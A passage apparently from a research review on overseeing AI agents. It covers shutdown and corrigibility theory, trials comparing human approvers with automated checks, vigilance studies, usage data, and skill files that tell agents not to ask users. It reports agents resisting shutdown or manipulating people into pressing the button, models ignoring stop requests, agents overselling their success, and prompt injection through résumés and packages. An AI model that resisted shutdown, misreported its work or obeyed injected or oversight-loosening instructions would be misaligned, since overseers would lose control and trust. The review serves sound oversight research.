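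Making an agent uncertain only about how to achieve its goal doesn't make it accept shutdown either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

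In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that the AI may then have reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, an agent might have a record that some files are backed up, while an overseer who can't see the record sensibly refuses to let it delete them. Some simple attempts to make the AI more deferential can backfire under these conditions. Giving the overseer a better view of the agent's work may therefore affect the agent's incentives as well as her judgement.

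The original game also has only one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps, and at each step the agent either acts or asks. In this version, the incentive to ask comes from the rewards the agent learns from, and the agent can learn to ask when the risk is high and act alone when doing so is safe.

These models describe agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. An agent built on a language model may not work that way, so the calculations are more useful for designing incentives than for predicting what a particular agent will do.

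### Safe interruptibility

Frequently interrupting a learning system may teach it to avoid interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do that instead.

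A system is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do, so that it comes to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong achieve this by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the system's own behaviour, not as part of the task.

Whether people can interrupt a system without teaching it to avoid interruption depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the system will make the best available choice next, so forcing a different choice doesn't distort the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that came next, even if a person forced it, and so learns to avoid situations where people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

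Orseau and Armstrong's proofs require the system to keep exploring, so the stop button must sometimes fail early in training. They prove that one schedule for making the button more reliable over time is sufficient. With the schedule's adjustable constant set to 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps; a smaller constant makes failures rarer. They leave open whether the button could become reliable sooner, and whether every learning method can be made safe in this way.

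Ignoring interruptions is also wrong when the agent knows one is coming. If the deployer shuts the agent down at 2 a.m. every night, an agent that ignores the shutdown might start the password change at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong say that planned interruptions, which the agent should prepare for, may need a completely different solution.

### Corrigibility

Safe interruptibility deals with what a system learns from past interruptions. An agent could also resist a stop simply because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they set five requirements for one with a shutdown button:

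1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It makes sure that any further agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. If the task earns 10 and shutting down earns 2, the agent would give up as much as 8 in reward to prevent a press that was otherwise certain to happen. If shutting down earns 15, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

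Soares and colleagues examined a remedy called utility indifference, which adds enough to the agent's reward for shutting down to match the reward it expects from continuing. In the first case, it adds 8. The agent then has no reason to give up any reward to change the chance of the button being pressed.

Unfortunately, the system also has no reason to put any effort into keeping the button working. For example, when writing software for a fleet of construction machines, it will leave out the shutdown function if including one takes any effort. The background scripts in *Agents of Chaos*, which had no stopping condition, are a mundane version of the same problem.

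The remedy also gives the agent an incentive to avoid bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the top-up depends on what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent calculates that the plan is worth 10.

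Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal met all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a method that works with any goal and meets all the requirements except the one about further agents, which an extension addresses. It also criticises a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which an agent compares only futures in which it runs for the same length of time, and so gains nothing by running longer. The paper objects that this can reduce performance and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

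*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, so that an AI that escaped human control would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such an agent might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the shutdown button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, but the incentive is still worrying in software that can act on other people's systems.

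The problem may be less general than this work suggests. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to continue and still stop on request. This answers only part of the worry, since such a dog might also run off before its owner notices. Thorstad's stronger point is that, although staying on helps with many goals, an agent may have several at once, including respect for what people want, and whether it resists depends on the balance between them.

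Thorstad also argues that the proposed solutions greatly reduce performance, which may not be justified if agents rarely resist. Biyani and colleagues tested seven recent models and found that none complied with every request to stop.

A deployer therefore needs a way to stop an agent without its cooperation, such as a lease that the receiving systems enforce. The agent must not be able to renew the lease itself or get a new one through another agent it has started.

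## Experiments on people who approve or watch automated actions

The 13.6% refusal rate in the off-switch example comes from a trial of people who approved a coding agent's actions. The trial, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared these people with an automated check.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands.

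The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. In a sample this large, chance could easily move the testers' figure by two percentage points, but probably not by much more. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands got past the tester but not the check, and 6 got past the check but not the tester. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
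|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic did not publish a combined result, but it can be calculated from these counts. Requiring both the person and the check to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so the person added 0.6 percentage points.

The testers did worst on the commands that the check let through, where they could have helped most. They refused only 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked. Apparently, people often had difficulty with commands for the same reasons the check did.

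The check could instead pass suspicious commands to a person, who can let them run. On the trial's figures, this would have stopped only the 137 commands in the top left of the table, or 13%, which is slightly worse than having no check. The real result would probably be better, because people who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully, but it could still be poor. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 44 people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. A language model flagged all seven, and the participants then approved 46% of them.

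Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 prompts a day, of which 5 are dangerous. At the trial's rates, human reviewers would let through about 4.3 of the 5, and the check would let through about 0.55. Over a year, roughly 1,580 dangerous actions would get through with human review and 200 with the check. At the 20 seconds per review assumed earlier, human review would also take 56 hours of work a day in total.

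The check also blocks some harmless actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of the check, cites an Anthropic figure of 0.4% for such mistakes. At that rate, the check would stop about 40 harmless actions a day along with the 4 or 5 dangerous ones. A person could review all of these in 15 minutes, and one in ten would be dangerous, compared with one in 2,000 of the original prompts.

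### What could bias the result

Anthropic sells the tool that contains the check, and it published the results together with its decision to switch the check on by default. Even without any cheating, 89% is too high an estimate for dangers nobody thought of if the same idea of a dangerous command shaped both the check and the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the check on 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left open how far the agent could go. The check missed a considerably larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had earlier reported for real use, largely because it did not monitor edits to files.

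The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, so their 13.6% may be lower than the rate among developers protecting their own work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

The dangerous command also had no connection to the task, which should have made it easier for anyone reading to spot. This probably helped the check too, since it compares each action with what the user asked for. However, the testers did not know which database was live or which files had backups, and a developer who knows these things can judge some commands better.

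Finally, every command was *clearly* dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on over 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's job, for example by reading stored passwords. One command looked like a routine analysis of the project but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 65% of the time, even though the game displayed the script just above the prompt. The testers' 13.6% is therefore probably too high for disguised dangers.

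A disguised attack may also get past the check. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the commands still got through. He describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download an ordinary-looking helper program that steals data, and he doubts any version of the check could stop it.

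The game's players caught 66% of threats, almost five times the testers' rate. The players knew threats were coming, and about a third of the commands they saw were dangerous. Many of the testers could probably have recognised the dangerous command if they had been looking for one. In everyday work, dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than one per session, so an overseer has even less reason to look for them. The players' alertness also led to false alarms, with 45% of them blocking a harmless command that clears out old build files.

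The biases don't all favour the same side, and nobody has measured them. But human reviewers would have to do more than six times better to match the check's 89%. Even in conditions that favoured people, the players reached only 66%, and a group in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action refused 60% of those that went too far. The check's advantage on plainly dangerous commands looks too large to be an artefact, but the trial provides little evidence about how well either the reviewers or the check handle subtler ones.

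### Why attention falls

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention after many similar prompts is called approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the fastest clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position.

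Older experiments followed the same people over time. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes Mackworth's test, in which people watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its moves. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply during the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

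A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance, could also reduce or remove the decline (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for any deployer whose main safeguard is an instruction to review carefully.

Mackworth's task resembles watching an agent from on the loop, where the overseer does nothing until something looks wrong. A human in the loop instead approves actions repeatedly and must withhold approval on the rare occasion when an action is dangerous. Psychologists use a similar task, in which people respond to frequent items and withhold the response to rare ones. A lapse of attention in this task produces a wrong action, whereas in Mackworth's task it produced no response.

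Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell a target from a non-target from their willingness to report one. It measures the ability as

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For an approver, a hit is refusing a dangerous action and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one. Suppose reviewers at first refuse 17% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones, and later refuse only 5% of the dangerous ones. If they are just as able to tell the two apart but less willing to refuse, their refusals of harmless actions should fall to about 0.5%. If those refusals stay at 3%, the reviewers have lost some of the ability itself.

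Klein and Feltmate trace this dispute to 1963, when two studies reached opposite conclusions, and add a third possibility, that people stop looking at the display. This is hard to distinguish from a combination of the other two. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent work that found firmer evidence for unwillingness and lapses than for lost ability. If that also holds for approval prompts, making it easier to refuse might help more than training people to recognise danger. Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so its trial can't show whether the finding holds there.

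Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, sets in much faster. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020) links habituation to the basic tendency of neurons to respond less to a repeated stimulus.

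Readers can sensibly spend less time on a message they have already read, but approval prompts look alike even when they contain different commands. An overseer who has learned to recognise the prompt may stop reading the command.

A warning can still interrupt a routine. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026) reports that fraud warnings slowed people's responses in laboratory experiments on mobile payments, especially when the risk was moderate. The slower responses suggest that people were thinking about the payment, but they don't prove that anyone made a better decision.

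### When the software is usually right

Overseers can miss failures for reasons other than fatigue. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the system was.

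That last result matters for agents because people use them so they can do something else in the meantime. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Microsoft researchers tested an agent that operates a web browser, and eight of the first twelve participants wanted to leave it running and come back later. The 1993 experiment suggests that a person with no other duties would oversee the agent much better, but then the agent would have to save enough work to cover that person's wages.

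Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) distinguishes this complacency from automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when it is wrong or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. Both affect experts and beginners. The review concludes that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Teams are also susceptible, so adding a second approver may provide less protection than it would if the two judged independently.

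An experiment on programmers produced much the same pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the requirements in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

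In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they checked well. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that making people wait would help. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed, which casts doubt on products that promise to detect inattention with sensors.

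Programming skill did make a difference here. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The advanced group had only seven people, but one would expect skill to help when finding the error requires understanding the code. Experience with AI agents did not help.

### Design changes that have been tried

Interrupting people seems to help them notice compromised agents. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people working with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent, for instance, recommended a job candidate because of an instruction hidden in the résumé. With only a static notice that agents can be unsafe, 8.6% of participants later reported anything unusual, even counting those who answered "unsure". A reminder that stayed in view raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised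 it to 25.0%. Both groups did clearly better than the group with only the static notice, but each had just 60 people, so the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance.

Three quarters of the people who got the interrupting alert still noticed nothing, and many people who missed an attack despite a reminder or an alert trusted agents more afterwards. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". Technical expertise didn't help in this study. IT professionals reported something odd slightly less often than other participants (6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice), although this difference could also be due to chance. The IT professionals had to suspect the agent itself, unlike the programmers with the hidden defects, and skill at judging its output may not help with that.

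Clearer displays have had mixed results. In the first of the Microsoft studies, participants found the agent's record of its steps long and repetitive. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although there were only two. The researchers then tried several summaries. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable.

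The final version instead listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, twelve participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, though twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A deployer who judged the display by speed and users' confidence would have thought it a clear success.

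*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) found a similar imbalance in a larger experiment. When an automated adviser showed more of its reasoning, people accepted its correct advice 94% of the time, up from 88%, but became no better at rejecting its wrong advice. Explanations may help people use good software without helping them catch bad software, which matters more for safety.

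Letting people write rules in advance may reduce approval fatigue, but it can also let more overreaching actions through. Yan let 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private data. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but people stopped about 40% of overreaching actions, some 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action.

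The rules themselves caused little of the harm. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The difference was especially large for reading private messages (74% against 35%) and posting publicly that the user was travelling (48% against 21%). Yan's experiment doesn't explain why. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt that they had dealt with the risk.

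Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, but someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. Yan also added people to the rules group after the first round of random assignment had ended, which makes that comparison less reliable. The safest conclusion is that a rule protects people only if it determines whether an action goes ahead, since the 16 "never" rules stopped every action they covered.

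Showing people their own mistakes may be more promising. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the rise, since there was no group without feedback, but the result fits Mackworth's finding that feedback slows the decline.

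The effect of seeing a failure seems to wear off quickly, though. Participants fixed 50% of hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 9% (1 of 11) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples were small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds, a deployer who plants known errors to keep reviewers alert will have to plant them often, and each one will take reviewers' time away from real actions.

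## Usage data from deployed AI agents

Companies that sell agents have records of how customers supervise them in real work. The records cover many more people than any experiment, but they only show what happens inside the product. They don't show whether a developer read the code an agent wrote in another program, whether a colleague reviewed it before release, or how the same person supervises an agent built on another company's model.

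Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of usage records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and lets researchers follow a session from start to finish. The other covers almost a million individual tool calls made through the public API, which connects customers' own software to Anthropic's models. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records themselves, so a language model classified them.

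### How long agents work between instructions

A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The overseer in the earlier reaction-time example needed 100 seconds to notice a problem and stop the agent, so most turns would end before she could intervene, and she could only check the result.

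Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell slightly after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so in this dataset too, most turns were short and a few were very long.

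Neither source shows what the person was doing while the agent was running, so a developer who watches it for 45 minutes leaves the same record as one who goes to lunch.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

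Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change of method that makes supervision better targeted. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The same figures could also mean less supervision. A user who has turned prompts off can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Suppose each turn produces five prompts and the user refuses 3% of them, so that about 14% of turns contain a refusal. If she also interrupts 5% of turns, she corrects the agent in up to 19% of turns. If she then switches to auto-approve and interrupts 9% of turns, she corrects it in only that 9%.

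Users interrupted agents to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that.

The comparison is also between different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, or may take on harder tasks that need more steering.

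To tell the two readings apart, researchers could follow the same users before and after those users turned on auto-approve, and measure what share of wrong actions each user stopped before they did damage. If supervision had become better targeted, that share would hold steady or rise, but if it fell, users would be supervising less, however often they interrupted. The count would have to include refused prompts and repairs made outside the product, such as restoring an earlier version of a file. Serious mistakes are rare, so researchers would probably have to plant harmless ones.

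Data on Anthropic's own staff have the same ambiguity. From August to December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen only because a better agent needs fewer corrections. But staff may also have stopped checking for problems that don't prevent a task from succeeding, such as an exposed password, and the success rate would not show whether they had.

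### What people approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company sees the high acceptance rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated check for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The check doesn't get tired, yet it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. The trial with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

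The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read some of what an agent shows them. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, while a prompt often concerns whether a technical command is safe. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, so 39% is not the rate at which people catch errors. An agent can also run a dangerous command while carrying out a good plan.

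Many actions run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Some (5%) allowed every command, and 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

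Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed all commands beginning with the word "python".

These rules also affect how to interpret the 97% approval rate. People presumably write rules for commands they always approve, so the remaining prompts should involve less routine commands. If the rate stayed at 97% as rules became more common, it would therefore be more worrying than the same rate without rules.

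### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, the score for deleting rows from a company's live database.

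Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

This doesn't prove that the check prevented harm, because both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions. Suppose the two modes were equally safe but the safety systems flagged sessions with the check more often, perhaps because a blocked action looks alarming in the log. The following invented numbers would produce exactly the published rates:

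| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 24 | 24 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users who do so put their riskiest sessions in the manual group. Manual approval would then look more dangerous even if it reduced harm.

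Under "manual approval", a person also did not necessarily approve every command, because users' own rules let many through without a prompt. The automated check suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of the difference could come from suspending careless rules, which a deployer could do without an automated check.

A convincing test would assign accounts to the two modes at random, then grade a random sample of all their sessions without revealing the mode to the grader. Given the testers' results, the check probably prevents some harm that people would have approved, but the flagged sessions give no reliable estimate of how much.

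### Human involvement and irreversible actions

The API data from the February study cover a wider range of work, although software engineering still accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Anthropic found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

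The 73% is the share of actions for which the classifying model found signs of a person in the surrounding text, not the share a person approved in advance. The model sometimes wrongly counted a customer's message that the agent was processing. When it found no human involvement, the text nearly always showed none. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper limit on the involvement visible in its records. Anthropic's customers may also have people review results later in their own systems, which the API data would not include.

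Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that involvement is lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come from more experienced users.

The 0.8% figure suggests that requiring human approval only for irreversible actions could be feasible. An organisation whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have 80 to review, which would take about 27 minutes at 20 seconds each. However, it would have to identify those actions before they happen, which can be difficult because a script with a harmless name may delete something important.

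A small share of actions can also affect a large share of tasks. If a task takes 50 tool calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks will include at least one irreversible action. These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so the share of tasks affected would be lower overall but much higher in those kinds of work. Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, which gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many small, reversible edits.

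### Several agents per person

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to report the largest number of Codex agents each user had working at once during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% never had more than one, and 28.6% had five or more at some point.

The reviewer in the queueing example could supervise about four agents before the workload became too heavy. OpenAI's workers can run more, partly because their agents rarely pause for approval. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated check approved 713 of these and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and only three actions reached a person.

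Users at the 99th percentile at OpenAI had about 71 hours of agent work running per day, equivalent to nine agents throughout an eight-hour day or three around the clock. A person who spent the whole working day reviewing that work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. The median worker had 2.5 hours of agent work a day and could review it much more thoroughly. OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents, so its figures are more useful as a hint of where other companies may be heading than as a description of their current use.

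Users are also requesting more work in a single instruction. Johnston and colleagues used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request per month estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports a similar divide. In its most active group, 86.6% of users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile of use. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write that switching between several agents makes approval fatigue worse.

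### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can make supervision easier by pausing on its own when it is unsure. In the February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

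Unlike Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification. In their Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in about 4.5% of turns and the agent asked in about 3%. The two studies cover different users and months, and they may count different things. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes gathering test results, which isn't obviously a request for clarification. So it is unclear whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Neither count shows whether the agent asked at the right moments, since an agent that asks about trivial choices and then deletes a database without asking would score well on both.

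Most corrections in Baumann and colleagues' data came after the agent had finished its turn. Users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. This after-the-fact review suits unreleased code.

Frequent objections from users don't guarantee that they notice security problems. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent had written more than 99% of the code that users kept, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both kinds of session, though the projects may have differed in other ways. The agent's own account of its work can also mislead users. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of these sessions.

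Agents' questions also take up the human attention they are meant to save. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers two coding agents that have both paused and are waiting for the same person. Both questions may be reasonable, but if one agent finds its answer in the project's files, the person is free to help the other. The paper also mentions customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose thresholds for handing a case to a person can change when staffing is tight. In such a system, a fall in questions might just mean that fewer staff were available to answer them.

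### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

An agent's instructions also affect whether it pauses, and strangers write some of those instructions. A skill is a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% in March 2026 to 26.6% in June.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million different English-language skills from public GitHub projects. They looked for instructions that reduce human control, such as "proceed without asking the user", and ones that increase it, such as those to wait for approval before releasing software.

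A search for 36 kinds of phrase produced 1.37 million candidate passages. Keywords were not enough to classify them. For example, "push without confirmation" means the reverse under the heading "Never". Sanko therefore labelled or reviewed 2,097 passages by hand using written rules. A language model independently labelled 1,000 of these, and in the final round its agreement with him was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a program to classify the rest.

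They found that 5.8% of skills, about 88,000, contained at least one instruction that loosens oversight, and 16.9% contained one that tightens it. Of the loosening instructions, 70.1% applied unconditionally rather than only in specific settings, such as a test environment. Someone who installed ten skills at random would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one with a loosening instruction.

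Many of these instructions are mundane. The most common kind, at 33.9%, adds an option such as "--yes" to a command so that it doesn't stop for confirmation, which is often harmless when installing a standard package. Instructions to skip confirmation from the user made up 27.4%, and instructions to keep going made up 16.0%. More worryingly, skills that run commands, install software or use administrator rights were more likely to loosen oversight than other skills with the same amount of text about oversight, and had no extra safeguards to compensate. About 12,500 skills combined a loosening instruction with administrator rights, destructive commands or running code straight from the internet.

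The true share is probably higher than 5.8%. The classifier found only 61% of the loosening instructions in a test set, and about 30% of those it flagged were false positives. The phrase search had already missed many others, perhaps two thirds, though that estimate is very uncertain.

Sanko and Tian measured the contents of the files, not how agents act on them. A skill can't switch off a prompt that the product enforces, but it can stop the agent from asking a question it would have asked voluntarily, or lead the agent to use an option that bypasses a check. The product's log might then show that approval prompts were switched on, even though the agent had instructions not to consult anyone.

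A few people are responsible for most of the spread of these instructions. Only 1.1% of the distinct passages that loosen oversight account for half of all occurrences, and people who adapt a skill rarely change what it says about oversight. Correcting a few popular skills would therefore help many future users, although existing copies would keep the old wording until someone updated them.

### Which products let people step in

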